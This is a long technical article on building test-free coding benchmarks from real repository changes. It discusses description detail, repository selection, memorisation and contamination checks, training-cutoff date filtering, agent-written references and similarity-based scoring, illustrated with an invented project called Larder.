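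Some companies can avoid rewriting by using logs of developers' requests to a coding assistant, which public projects rarely have. Jha and colleagues use the exact requests that Meta's developers typed, and keep only changes that came from a single conversation. They argue that a description rebuilt from the change's records loses the developer's tone and may be ambiguous. They also drop requests that identify the finished change, such as "address the CI failure on diff D123", because the agent could look it up. Descriptions taken from public projects should omit issue and pull request numbers for the same reason.

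### How much the level of detail matters

*A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly the description affects scores. The study was designed to measure whether an agent works better with prepared knowledge about a repository, such as a guide to what each component does. It freezes the repository at a date T₀ and builds the knowledge only from what existed then. The tasks come from pull requests merged after T₀ and by a later date, T₁. The same agent attempts each task with and without the prepared knowledge, and all other conditions stay the same.

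So far they have reported only the runs without the knowledge, so the paper doesn't show whether it helps. It does test the effect of the task's wording. A model rewrote each pull request at four levels of detail, and the agent had to name the files that needed changing. The score was file-level F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards naming all the right files and no wrong ones. The table shows how Larder's fix might read at each level, next to the real scores of the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, on two open-source projects.

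| Level | Larder's fix at this level | F1 on DragonFly | F1 on React |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Fix a crash with undated items. | 0.295 | 0.234 |
| Concise | Fix a crash in the expiry report when an item has no date. | 0.546 | 0.510 |
| Contextual | The expiry report crashes if any item has no date. The spreadsheet export has the same problem. Both should list undated items after all the others. | 0.724 | 0.606 |
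| Guided | The contextual text, plus: check for a missing date before sorting, using a helper that the report and export share. | 0.808 | 0.808 |

The two weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, improved in the same way. On DragonFly, the wording of the descriptions mattered more than the choice of model. Sonnet 4 scored 0.683 with guided descriptions, while Opus 4.6 scored 0.546 with concise ones. Comparing models can therefore mislead if they received descriptions at different levels.

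Many attempts failed completely, which the averages do not show. On the 90 tasks from React, the three models together named no correct file in 60.2% of attempts with minimal descriptions, 18.5% with contextual ones and 3.5% with guided ones. The share of attempts that found every correct file rose from 14.4% with minimal descriptions to 59.8% with guided ones.

Sun and colleagues recommend the contextual level, because it makes most tasks solvable but still requires the agent to search the repository. This seems right. They also write that the largest gain often comes between concise and contextual, but in their DragonFly results, all three models gained most between minimal and concise. Under one of the paper's definitions, the concise description is the first to name the affected component. That can come close to naming the file, so some of the gain may be leakage. It's hard to be sure,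 because a second definition describes the levels slightly differently and Sun and colleagues did not publish their prompts.

The experiment covers only two repositories, has no confidence intervals and scores the choice of files rather than the code. Every task also starts from the repository at T₀ rather than at the base commit of its pull request. A later pull request may edit a file that did not exist at T₀ or build on work done in between, so some answers may be impossible to find. The single snapshot makes sense for testing shared knowledge, but a benchmark that asks for patches should restore each change's base commit. Freezing the repository does not prevent contamination either.

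The four levels also mix details about what the program should do with details about where to change it, though a builder can control the two separately. Models need the first kind to meet requirements such as listing undated items last. The second kind mostly saves them searching, but it reveals part of the answer if the score depends on finding the right files. Descriptions should therefore state every required behaviour that a user would notice and leave out file names, function names and how to fix the code.

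### The finished task record

The script stores the record of Larder's fix in two places. One holds what the model receives, and the other holds what only the grader and the builder may read.

| Field | Content | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Task ID | `k7f2`, chosen at random | Model, grader and builder |
| Code | All project files at the base commit, without the history | Model, grader and builder |
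| Description | The expiry report crashes if any item has no date. The spreadsheet export has the same problem. Both should list undated items after all the others. | Model, grader and builder |
| Recorded change | The patch: 19 lines added, 5 removed | Grader and builder |
| Files changed | `larder/report.py`, `larder/item.py`, `larder/export.py` | Grader and builder |
| Origin | Base commit `7c1e0a4`, pull request 212, merged 12 October 2026 | Builder |
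| Source text | The original pull request text and the reviewer's comment | Builder |
| Writing method | The model and prompt that produced the description | Builder |

The task ID is random because an agent could use a name like `larder-212` to look up the pull request. Storing the answer separately also prevents someone from accidentally copying it into the model's workspace with the task folder. Recording each description's source text and writing method lets the builder trace a bad description to its cause, then rewrite every affected task without mining the history again.

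## Choosing repositories

Grading without tests uses the developers' recorded change as the standard, so their mistakes become part of it. A careless change does limited harm when a benchmark is graded with tests, because a model can pass with better code than the developers wrote.

If Larder's developers had merged pull request 212 before the reviewer noticed the export, the recorded change would have left one of the two crashes in place. A model that fixed both would have lost points under a closeness formula for editing a file the developers didn't touch. A builder can't inspect thousands of changes for such gaps, but can choose projects whose developers leave fewer of them.

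### Signs of a careful project

A script can estimate how carefully a project's developers work from its last hundred or so merged pull requests.

| Signal | What to measure | Why it helps | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before merging | Share of pull requests with comments or approval from a person other than the author | A second reader may catch omissions, as with Larder's export | Approval can be a formality, and a careful lone maintainer has no reviewers |
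| Focused changes | Median files and lines per pull request | Small changes are less likely to mix purposes | They may also be trivial |
| Informative messages | Share that explain the problem being solved | They supply material for the task description | Coding agents can write fluent messages for poor changes |
| Active maintenance | Time since a person last committed | Someone is there to correct mistakes | Bots can make an abandoned project look busy |

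Benchmark builders should check directly whether pull requests were reviewed, because merging no longer implies review. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), a commercial index of public coding activity, includes a sample of 268 merged pull requests from coding agents. All came from repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten GitHub stars. Only 44% of the pull requests had a human reviewer other than the author.

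Many benchmark builders also set a minimum number of stars. Sehgal and colleagues required 100 for *FORMULACODE*. A minimum removes most coursework and toy projects, but stars measure how much attention a project has received rather than how carefully it is maintained, and an abandoned project keeps its stars.

Strict rules still leave plenty of projects. In *Agentic Much?*, a study of how developers use coding agents, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) kept repositories with at least 10 stars, 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and one commit in the previous three months. They excluded forks, which are copies that other people develop separately. That left 130,621 projects, enough for a builder to require review as well.

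Selecting projects by rule is better than picking them by hand. Sehgal and colleagues warn that hand-picked sets keep reusing the same projects and become less representative of the wider range of real work. A person can still read ten recent changes from each shortlisted project, which takes little time and doesn't involve labelling tasks.

### The best-kept projects are often the most familiar

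Choosing repositories for quality can increase contamination. The projects that do best on quality signals are often popular, and popular projects probably appear most often in training data. Their code also turns up in forks, tutorials and other benchmarks.

*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) tested for this effect by giving models too little information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to name the files that the developers changed to fix an issue, without seeing any code. In one version of the test they saw only the issue, and in the other they also saw a list of the repository's file paths.

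The test covered all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and three comparison sets. The first set was 500 issues from BeetleBox, a collection of bug reports. These issues came from five popular Python projects that are not in Verified, such as Ansible and Apache Airflow. The other two sets were the January 2025 (109 issues) and September 2025 (50 issues) editions of SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds new tasks. The table shows the results when the models saw only the issue.

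| Source of issues | All files named: Claude 3.5 | All files named: Claude 3.7 | At least one named: Claude 3.5 | At least one named: Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0% | 63.2% | 72.8% | 71.0% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 12.0% | 43.0% | 44.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4% | 19.3% | 34.9% | 38.5% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0% | 8.0% | 34.0% | 30.0% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues describe the all-files results as almost six times better than on BeetleBox and about three times better than on SWE-rebench. The first ratio is actually 5.3, and the second ranges from 3.3 to 7.9 depending on the model and the edition. With file paths, they report ratios of about four and two.

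These ratios probably overstate the role of memory. Naming every file is harder when a fix touches more of them, and the study doesn't report how many files the fixes touched in each set. When one correct file was enough, the models did only 1.6 to 1.7 times better on Verified than on BeetleBox. When given file paths, Claude 3.5 did slightly better on the January SWE-rebench issues (87.2%) than on Verified (83.6%). But when given only the issue, both models were about twice as likely to name a correct file on Verified as on SWE-rebench, which is hard to explain without some memory of the projects or the tasks.

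BeetleBox's projects are popular too, so popularity alone can't explain the high scores on Verified. Prathifkumar and colleagues conclude that the models had probably seen the benchmark's own tasks. They also cite an earlier study in which OpenAI's o3 reached 76% on a similar test with SWE-bench, while accuracy on repositories outside SWE-bench stayed below 53%. Builders should therefore avoid repositories that a well-known benchmark already uses, but they needn't reject every popular project.

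Sehgal and colleagues found no simple link between popularity and performance either. They divided repositories into five groups by stars and compared the agents' speed-ups with those of human experts. The agents generally did worst in the second most popular group, with 6,371 to 10,343 stars. This is weak evidence about memorisation, though, because an agent that had memorised the expert's change would only have matched the expert's speed-up.

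### Testing a repository for memorised text

A more direct check is to see whether a model can recite a project's files. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DEVOPS-GYM*, a benchmark of building, monitoring and repairing Java and Go software, used such a test to choose repositories:

1. Take 20 snippets from the project's build files, test files and configuration for automated checks.
2. From a random starting point in each snippet, give the model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words).
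3. Ask the model to continue, and compare its next 50 tokens with the real ones.
4. Mark the snippet as high-risk if any measure of similarity exceeds its limit.
5. Divide the number of high-risk snippets by the number tested, and reject the repository if the result is 20% or more.

There are five measures. A snippet is high-risk if

- its edit similarity, where 1 means identical, is above 0.7,
- more than 30 tokens match from the start, which two almost identical measures count,
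- the two texts share an unbroken run of more than 30 tokens anywhere, or
- its BLEU score, which counts short sequences of words that the texts have in common, is above 0.5.

If a model recited three of 20 snippets from Larder, the rate would be 15% and the builder would accept the project. A fourth would raise the rate to 20% and rule Larder out. With so few snippets, luck matters a lot. The 95% confidence interval around three in 20 runs from about 5% to 36%, and a project with a true rate of 30% would still pass about 11% of the time. Some published rates evidently rest on even fewer snippets. The rate for the web server Caddy, for example, is 26.67%, which is possible with 15 snippets (four recited) but not with 20.

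The result also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 56% of the snippets from Beego, a Go web framework, while GPT-4o reproduced none. Of the 19 repositories in the published results, four had rates under 20% with both models, and 11 had an average rate under 20%. Requiring both rates to be under 20% is safer for a benchmark that compares models, since memorization by one model can distort the ranking. Builders should also repeat the test for each new model.

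Some matches are false alarms, because build files are similar across projects. The testing framework JUnit had the lowest match rate of any repository, at 10%, which Tang and colleagues attribute to common patterns in public code.

The bigger weakness is that the probe can miss memorisation. It samples a project's files rather than the recorded changes, and it detects only near-exact recall. A model could fail to reproduce a build file and still have memorised how the developers fixed a particular bug, or which file they edited. The probe is therefore better at identifying heavily memorised repositories than at ruling out memorisation in the rest. The file-naming test is a good second check because a mined task already includes a description and a list of changed files.

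### Other places to find tasks

A builder can also look for code that models are less likely to have seen. Each source has a cost.

| Source | Why models may not know it | Openness | Realism | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleft projects | AI companies may avoid training on them | Anyone can inspect the tasks | Real, maintained software | The licence excludes many good projects |
| Private company code | The code was never public | Outsiders can't inspect the tasks or repeat the test | Real commercial work | Depends on which companies agree |
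| New projects | They did not exist during training | Anyone can inspect the tasks | Early-stage code, often with few reviewers | Short histories yield few tasks |
| Newly written tasks | The answers are new | Publishing the tasks exposes them to later models | Depends on the writers | Each task can take hours |

Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, require anyone who distributes a modified version of a program to share its source code on the same terms. An AI company might avoid training on such code for legal reasons, but nothing stops it from doing so. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) built 284 tasks from 18 copyleft repositories for *SWE Atlas*, and acknowledge that they can't rule out that models have trained on this code.

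They looked for signs of it in tasks that ask a model to reorganise code, where the reference answers come from merged pull requests. For each successful patch, they divided the number of added lines it shared with the reference by the number of distinct added lines across both patches. The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4, where 1 would mean identical additions.

Raghavendra and colleagues take this to mean that the models shared a third to a half of their added lines with the reference, but this measure understates that share. Two patches that each add 100 lines and have 68 in common score only 0.52. Much of the overlap could have arisen without copying, because most of these tasks specify the interface that the new code must have. But a few copied patches among many original ones might not show up in an average. The result makes widespread copying unlikely, but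 it doesn't show that the licence kept the code out of training.

Private code gives stronger protection. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) draws its 1,865 tasks from both copyleft projects and private commercial repositories. However, other researchers have to trust the builder's account of the private tasks' quality, which is a serious drawback because outside audits found so many faults in the public set. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the private code to the company that runs the model, so the builder needs an agreement that the company won't train on the code.

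Code from new projects can be public and still be absent from older training data, but these projects often lack the history and reviewers that make a good reference. They also rely most on coding agents. Robbes and colleagues found agents' configuration files, or mentions of them, in 26% of the youngest tenth of their projects and 8% of the oldest tenth. A builder who chooses new projects to avoid memorised code will therefore often get references that a model helped to write.

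Writing tasks from scratch gives the most control. Tang and colleagues read more than 1,000 real issues, then had experts plant similar faults in working software. Reproducing and checking one building or monitoring problem often took an expert more than ten hours. Coding agents could help the experts but not replace them, partly because the agents tended to plant a different fault that was easier to trigger. At ten hours each, 500 tasks would take 5,000 hours, so this approach suits a small comparison set better than a whole benchmark.

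For a large test-free benchmark, public projects with regular review are still the best main source, if established benchmarks don't already use them. A few dozen private or newly written tasks can serve as a check. If a model does much better than its rivals on the public tasks but not on the others, memorization is a likely reason, although the two sets may also differ in difficulty.

### When a model wrote the recorded change

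AI models now write a substantial share of merged code, though the available figures measure different things. In DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, developers at more than 500 organisations estimated how much of their merged code AI had written in early 2026. These self-reports may be far off. Some companies give higher figures. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), a study of what happens to agents' code after merging, cites a report that Google says AI generates 75% of its new code.

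Agents' work in public repositories can be counted directly, but only where it carries an agent's mark. Amplifying sampled 1,990 recent public pull requests in late November 2026 and found a mark on 17.8%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had marked 16.9% of the whole sample. These pull requests were newly opened, and some will never be merged. The share with an agent's mark varies by programming language. In October, it was 42.6% for Swift and 16.3% for Vue.

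This creates a bias that date limits can't remove. Suppose Claude Code had written Larder's fix last month. A Claude model that had never seen the fix, and so wasn't contaminated in the usual sense, might still choose similar names and divide the work in a similar way because a related model wrote the reference. A closeness formula would then give its patch a higher score than an equally good one from a GPT or Gemini model.

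Even a moderate bias could change a ranking. If Claude Code had written 17% of a benchmark's references and a Claude model gained ten points on each of those tasks, its overall score would rise by 1.7 points. The ten-point gain is hypothetical, and none of these surveys measured the real effect.

A script meant to remove changes that an agent wrote will miss most of them if it looks for only one kind of mark. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) identified 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining two methods. Searching for the agent's account as the author found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Most of the others named Claude in the commit message, for example as a co-author. OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, has many marked pull requests and almost no marked commits.

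A filter should therefore check authors, co-authors, commit messages, branch names and pull request labels. Robbes and colleagues compiled such rules for 63 agents. They checked samples of the files, commits and pull requests that the rules flagged, and at most 2% of each were clear false alarms. The larger problem is that the rules can miss changes made by a model, because developers can turn off the marks that agents leave, some tools leave none, and squashing a pull request into one commit can erase them.

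Filtering out commits that agents helped write also removes useful tasks, because many of those commits are features and bug fixes, which make better tasks than routine upkeep. Agent use is also more common in busy projects. Robbes and colleagues found agents' configuration files, or references to them, in 25% of the tenth of projects with the most pull requests, compared with 7% of the tenth with the fewest. Using changes from before 2025, when coding agents were rare, would avoid most agent-assisted commits, but current models have probably trained on those changes.

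A better approach is to keep the marked changes and record which agent wrote each one. The builder can then score every model separately on references from its own developer's agent, references from other companies' agents, and references with no mark. If a Claude model leads a GPT model by eight points on references from Claude Code but trails it on references from Codex and on unmarked ones, most of that lead probably comes from habits the Claude model shares with Claude Code. The builder should then leave both companies' references out when comparing the two models.

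## Using training cutoff dates

A model cannot learn a fix from text that did not exist when its developer gathered the training data. A benchmark that compares models should therefore use only changes that first became public after the latest training cutoff among them. This rule also covers release notes, tutorials and forks, because they can repeat a fix only after someone has written it. Benchmark builders can apply it without seeing the training data, which most AI companies keep secret.

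### How many tasks are left

Suppose a script finds 100 usable changes a month from January to June, and the builder wants to compare three models. Model A's training data runs through January, model B's through March and model C's through April. Only the changes from May and June come after all three cutoffs, so 200 of the 600 remain. If the builder adds a one-month margin in case some dates are slightly wrong, only June's 100 remain.

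With the months numbered from January = 1, the calculation is

tasks left = monthly supply × (last month mined − latest cutoff − margin)

or 100 × (6 − 4 − 1) = 100 in this case. A result below zero means that no tasks are left. The table adds model D, a new release whose training data ends in May.

| Models compared | Latest cutoff | Tasks left | Tasks left with a one-month margin |
|---|---|---|---|
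| A | End of January | 500 | 400 |
| A and B | End of March | 300 | 200 |
| A, B and C | End of April | 200 | 100 |
| A, B, C and D | End of May | 100 | 0 |

Adding model D halves the set of tasks, or empties it if the builder insists on the margin. The builder can recalculate the older models' scores from stored results for each task, without rerunning the models. But a score for model A from before D's release is no longer comparable with the new scores.

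Ranking the models requires a common set of tasks. If each model were scored on everything after its own cutoff, A would have 500 tasks and C would have 200, and A might rank higher only because February's tasks were easy.

Small sets also make scores noisy. If a model solves about half the tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly 7 points with 200 tasks and 10 points with 100. Test-free grading helps because it yields more tasks each month. The delay between a model's cutoff and its release also helps, because tasks accumulate in the meantime. If D came out at the start of October and the script had kept running, the builder would have 300 tasks from July, August and September on release day, even with the safety margin after the cutoff.

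### Which date counts

A recorded change has several dates, and they can be months apart.

| Date | What it records | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Author date | When someone first wrote the commit | The code may have stayed private for months afterwards |
| Commit date | When someone created the current version of the commit | Rebasing resets it, so old code looks new |
| Merge date | When the change joined the project's branch | Anyone could read an open pull request before then |
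| First public appearance | When an outsider could first read the code | Git doesn't record it |

Rebasing rewrites commits so that they start from a newer state of the project. Developers often do it just before a merge. Git also takes the author and commit dates from the developer's computer, so a wrong clock produces a wrong date.

Only the first public appearance matters for contamination, and the builder has to estimate it from the other dates. The fix to Larder, the invented kitchen program, might have had this history:

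| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 August | The developer writes the fix for the expiry report |
| 25 August | The developer uploads it to a public fork |
| 3 September | The developer opens pull request 212 |
| 9 October | After the review, the developer adds the export fix and rebases both commits |
| 12 October | The project merges the pull request |

If a model's training data ends on 30 September, filtering by commit date or merge date would wrongly keep this task, because most of the answer had already been public for five weeks. Filtering by the pull request's opening date correctly excludes it. If the cutoff is 31 August, filtering by opening date would also wrongly keep the task, because the fork had already been public for six days. Adding a one-month margin after the cutoff excludes the task in that case.

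A reasonable policy is to take the earlier of the pull request's opening date and the oldest author date among its commits, then add the margin. This will exclude some good tasks, such as a fix that a developer kept private for months, but a builder with plenty of candidates can accept that loss. The task record should therefore store these two dates as well as the merge date.

Some changes were public before they reached the branch that a script reads. A backport, for example, copies a fix from the main branch to an older release. If the project fixed a bug in January and backported the fix in June, a script reading the release branch could mistake the January fix for new code. Reading only the main branch avoids most of these copies, and Git can compute a fingerprint of a patch that ignores line numbers, which helps to find the rest. Large projects also develop major versions on public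 branches for a year or more and then merge everything at once. Fixes can also be copied between forks, and the project that a script reads may be the last to receive one.

### Evidence that dates matter

The first large test of this idea was *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo problems from Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests. The problems dated from 2010 to 2023, and both models' training data officially ended in September 2021.

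Roberts and colleagues counted how often each problem's name or ID appeared in public GitHub repositories, because a drop in scores after the cutoff could also mean that the later problems were harder. A model that had learned solutions from GitHub should do better on problems that appeared there more often, but only among problems from before the cutoff. They fitted a statistical model that used a problem's difficulty and GitHub count to predict the share of its test cases a language model would pass.

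| Model | Odds ratio before the cutoff (6,738 problems) | Odds ratio after the cutoff (1,378 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |

An odds ratio of 1 means that GitHub mentions made no difference. An odds ratio of 1.045 means that each step up on a logarithmic scale of mentions raised the odds of passing a test case by 4.5%, which would raise a pass rate from 50% to 51.1%. The effect is small, but for GPT-4 it disappeared after the cutoff, and the 95% ranges in brackets for before and after do not overlap. The ranges for GPT-3.5-Turbo do overlap, so its change is much less certain.

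*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison by date part of a benchmark. It collected 612 contest problems published between May 2023 and August 2024 and recorded each problem's contest date. This is a reliable publication date because contest organisers normally keep problems secret until then. Users can choose a period and see every model's score on the problems from it.

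Several models did much worse on problems published after their training cutoff or release. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems from LeetCode, an interview-practice site, and almost none of those from September. Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. Each month has only about 20 LeetCode problems, so the monthly figures are rough. Harder problems can't fully explain the declines, because GPT-4o's scores fell after November 2023 and DeepSeek's fell after August on the same series of problems.

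Scores fell mainly on LeetCode problems and stayed fairly steady on those from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. Old problems are therefore not always contaminated, and the date rule will discard many tasks that no model memorised.

A builder can use the discarded tasks to repeat this comparison. In the worked example, model C may have seen the changes from February to April, but model A can't have seen them, and neither can have seen those from May and June. If C leads A by 15 points on the earlier tasks and by 3 points on the later ones, contamination is a likely reason. With a few hundred tasks, a difference of a few points could be luck.

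### Models that can recite the recorded change

Those studies inferred contamination from scores. In February 2026, OpenAI looked for it directly in SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are all older than the models OpenAI tested. GPT-5 received each task's ID, description, recorded change and tests, and had 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it had memorized about the task. A judging model rated how much new detail each reply contained. Because GPT-5 had the answer and might have given it away, another judge checked the worst cases for hints, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

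GPT-5.2's recall of a Django fix was one of these. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method from which a change to the astronomy library Astropy had removed a few lines, and quoted the comment above those lines word for word. Given only a task ID and an instruction to recite, Gemini 3 Flash produced the task description's main details and the patch, including the line numbers.

OpenAI did not say how many of the 500 tasks showed evidence of memorisation, so the finding shows that it happens but not how much it raises scores. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete patch.

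Models can also learn about a change without memorising its code. The tests for one Django task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description never makes explicit. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, information that appears in the release notes. Filtering the patch out of the training data would not have removed this information, but the date rule would have excluded it, because the developers published the release notes after they wrote the change.

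### Benchmarks that keep adding tasks

Any fixed set of tasks eventually predates the training cutoffs of new models, so several projects add tasks continually, though none keeps up perfectly.

*SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated process that mines Python tasks from GitHub and checks them with tests. The process produced more than 21,000 tasks for training and testing agents, and a leaderboard uses recent ones. The February 2026 leaderboard (SWE-rebench, 2026) had 57 problems from 46 repositories. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 65.3%, and the top ten entries were within 5.3 points of each other, or about three problems.

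The leaderboard gives Opus a standard error of 0.66 points, which evidently reflects repeated runs on the same problems. Sampling only 57 problems gives a standard error of about 6 points, so a different set of 57 could easily have moved the score by much more. The order of the top ten is therefore weak evidence of which models are better.

The project seems to have recognised that its monthly sets were small. Its next update used larger batches, with 110 tasks from March, April and part of May 2026, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*. Harbor, which hosts benchmarks for agents, offers 860 of the leaderboard's tasks grouped by month, so users can apply their own date limits.

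Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere started SWE-bench-Live in 2025 with a similar plan. It began with 1,319 tasks from issues opened since 2024. Filtering by the issue's date is stricter than filtering by the merge date, because developers rarely publish a fix before someone reports the bug.

In *TestEvo-Bench* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026), an agent must write new tests or update old ones after a change to a Java program. The benchmark has 746 tasks of writing tests and 509 of updating them, drawn from commits made up to the end of 2025. Its project page has a filter for commits written after a model's training cutoff. Until the project adds newer commits, the filter leaves no tasks for a model trained on text from 2026.

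The pipeline reads the latest 300 commits of each project. In a project with infrequent commits, these can go back many years, and some tasks come from before 2015. A builder who wants recent tasks should select commits by date rather than by number.

Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the two strongest agents, both succeeded on 77.5% of the writing tasks. All the agents tended to do worse on newer tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents trained mostly on older code don't generalise well to newer code. Contamination or a change in task difficulty could also explain the decline, but a gradual decline is weaker evidence of contamination than a sudden fall at each model's cutoff would be. In their conclusion, they report the same decline for updating tests, although in their results they describe that track as more stable over time.

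Adding new tasks to a benchmark helps only if people use them. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, still used version 6 of LiveCodeBench in September 2026. That version's 1,055 problems end in April 2025, so none of them postdates the training cutoff of a model trained on later text.

### Unclear cutoffs and later training

The rule depends on knowing when a model's training data ends, but a company may publish no date or one that is easy to misread. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, listed January 2025 as the date up to which its knowledge was reliable and July 2025 as the end of its training data. The rule must use the later date. At 100 changes a month, a builder who used January would include 600 changes that the model might have seen.

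If a model has no published cutoff, its release date is a safe substitute, as long as the company doesn't update the model under the same name. Jain and colleagues use the release date in such cases. SWE-rebench uses it for every model and marks a result as possibly contaminated if any task is older than the model's release. This standard rules out many tasks. For example, it makes all 57 February problems suspect for GPT-5.4, whose version is dated 5 March 2026, although the model probably trained on little or nothing from February.

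A published cutoff may also describe only the main body of training text. Companies train their models further on smaller, selected datasets, which can be newer. Roberts and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on a small amount of data from after its cutoff. The risk is greater for coding models now, because companies train them on tasks from recent repository history. SWE-rebench's public tasks exist partly for that purpose. The relevant date is therefore the last date on which any stage of training took in new data. Few companies publish it, which is another reason to use the release date or a generous margin. Testing whether a model can recite a repository's files may expose some wrong cutoffs, but a model's failure to recite them doesn't prove that the cutoff is right.

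### Fixes that were public before the pull request

Developers often discuss a solution before anyone opens a pull request. A user might report Larder's crash in May and post a working fix in the same thread in June, long before the developer's first commit. The pull request would then have a later date than the answer. This is probably common, since Aleithan and colleagues found many SWE-bench issues that already contained the fix.

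A script can search the linked issue for code posted before the cutoff and drop the task if that code resembles the recorded change. It can keep a task whose old bug report contains no solution, because the report would show a model only the problem. Discussions on other sites are harder to find, so some tasks whose solutions were posted there will remain in the benchmark.

### Near copies of older code

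A change can be new to its project and still closely resemble code from other projects in a model's training data. Thousands of older programs must have sorted lists in which some items had no date. A model may have learned Larder's solution from them, and limiting Larder's history by date would not prevent this.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common such near copies are and how much they matter. They define a semantic duplicate as a training example that is worded differently from a test item but teaches a model enough to solve it. They call training on such examples soft contamination.

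The study used Olmo 3 because its training data is public. The search covered 1% of the main training text and all the data from later training stages, about 260 GB. A program found the passages closest in meaning to each test item, and a judging model was used to identify the real duplicates. Duplicates turned up for 75.9% of the test problems from Codeforces and for every problem in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. The Codeforces figure is a lower bound because the search covered so little of the main training text and the judging model missed some duplicates.

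Ordinary filters for removing test material from training data look for matching text, and they missed most of the duplicates for Codeforces and MBPP. The best single filter caught 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates, and all the filters together caught 10.9%. Together they caught only 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the MBPP exercises, then tested it on both halves to measure the effect on scores. Before this training, it scored 46.4%.

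| Extra training data | Score on exercises with duplicates | Score on the other exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| Reworded duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% |

Exact copies mostly helped with the half of the exercises they repeated, while reworded duplicates helped almost as much with the other half as with the half they reworded. The reworded duplicates also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate set of Python exercises, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so at least part of the gain looks like real learning about short Python programs. Training on similar passages that were not duplicates made little difference.

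Their most striking result came from testing a realistic amount of duplication, though with reasoning puzzles rather than code. For MBPP, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of passages were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples. They reproduced that rate for each of 125 story-based puzzles from MuSR by writing four reworded versions of each and putting the resulting 500 in a training set of 10,000. They then compared the scores with those of the same models trained without duplicates.

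| Model | Gain on puzzles with duplicates | Gain on the other puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

These gains may overstate the problem for MuSR itself, because the search found no natural duplicates of its puzzles in Olmo 3's data. The rate came from short, common Python exercises. Part of Olmo 3's 11.4-point gain arose because the version trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes through the data. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, reworded duplicates hardly helped, and one kind lowered scores by more than 8 points.

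Changes from real repositories are probably less likely than short exercises to have near copies in the training data, since most depend on a project's own code. Small, routine fixes are the most likely to have near copies. It is debatable whether such copies make a score unfair, because programmers also solve most problems by recognising them, and knowing the usual way to sort incomplete data makes a model more useful. The score becomes misleading if people take it as evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar problems.

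A builder can search the project's older changes for near copies of a task, but can't search a company's private training data. If Larder's developers had fixed the same crash in a shopping-list report two years earlier, the October fix would mostly repeat that work. A program that compares meaning as well as text can find such pairs. The builder can then drop the newer change or score these tasks separately to see whether a model's lead depends on them.

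## Scoring by comparison with the recorded change

The way to grade without tests that takes the least computation is to use a formula to compare the model's answer with what the developers did. A formula runs in a fraction of a second and always gives the same result, but it doesn't measure whether a fix works. Of the four common kinds, one compares the wording of the code, another compares the lists of edited files, a third counts how often the model picks the real patch from several, and a fourth measures how well the model predicts the developers' code.

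### Exact match and edit similarity

Exact match gives an answer 1 if it is identical to the developers' code and 0 otherwise. Edit similarity gives partial credit. It uses the edit distance, which is the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other:

edit similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

RepoBench and CrossCodeEval, two code-completion benchmarks from 2023, use both scores. The model is given part of a file and related code from the same repository, and must write the next line or statement. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) points out that such fragments often can't run on their own, which makes tests impractical.

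Suppose Larder's fix ends with the line `return dated + undated`, which puts the undated items after the sorted ones. The table compares four possible answers.

| Model's line | Does it work? | Exact match | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return dated + undated` | Yes | 1 | 1.00 |
| `return undated + dated` | No, undated items come first | 0 | 0.82 |
| `return [*dated, *undated]` | Yes | 0 | 0.76 |
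| `return list(chain(dated, undated))` | Yes, if the file imports `chain` | 0 | 0.56 |

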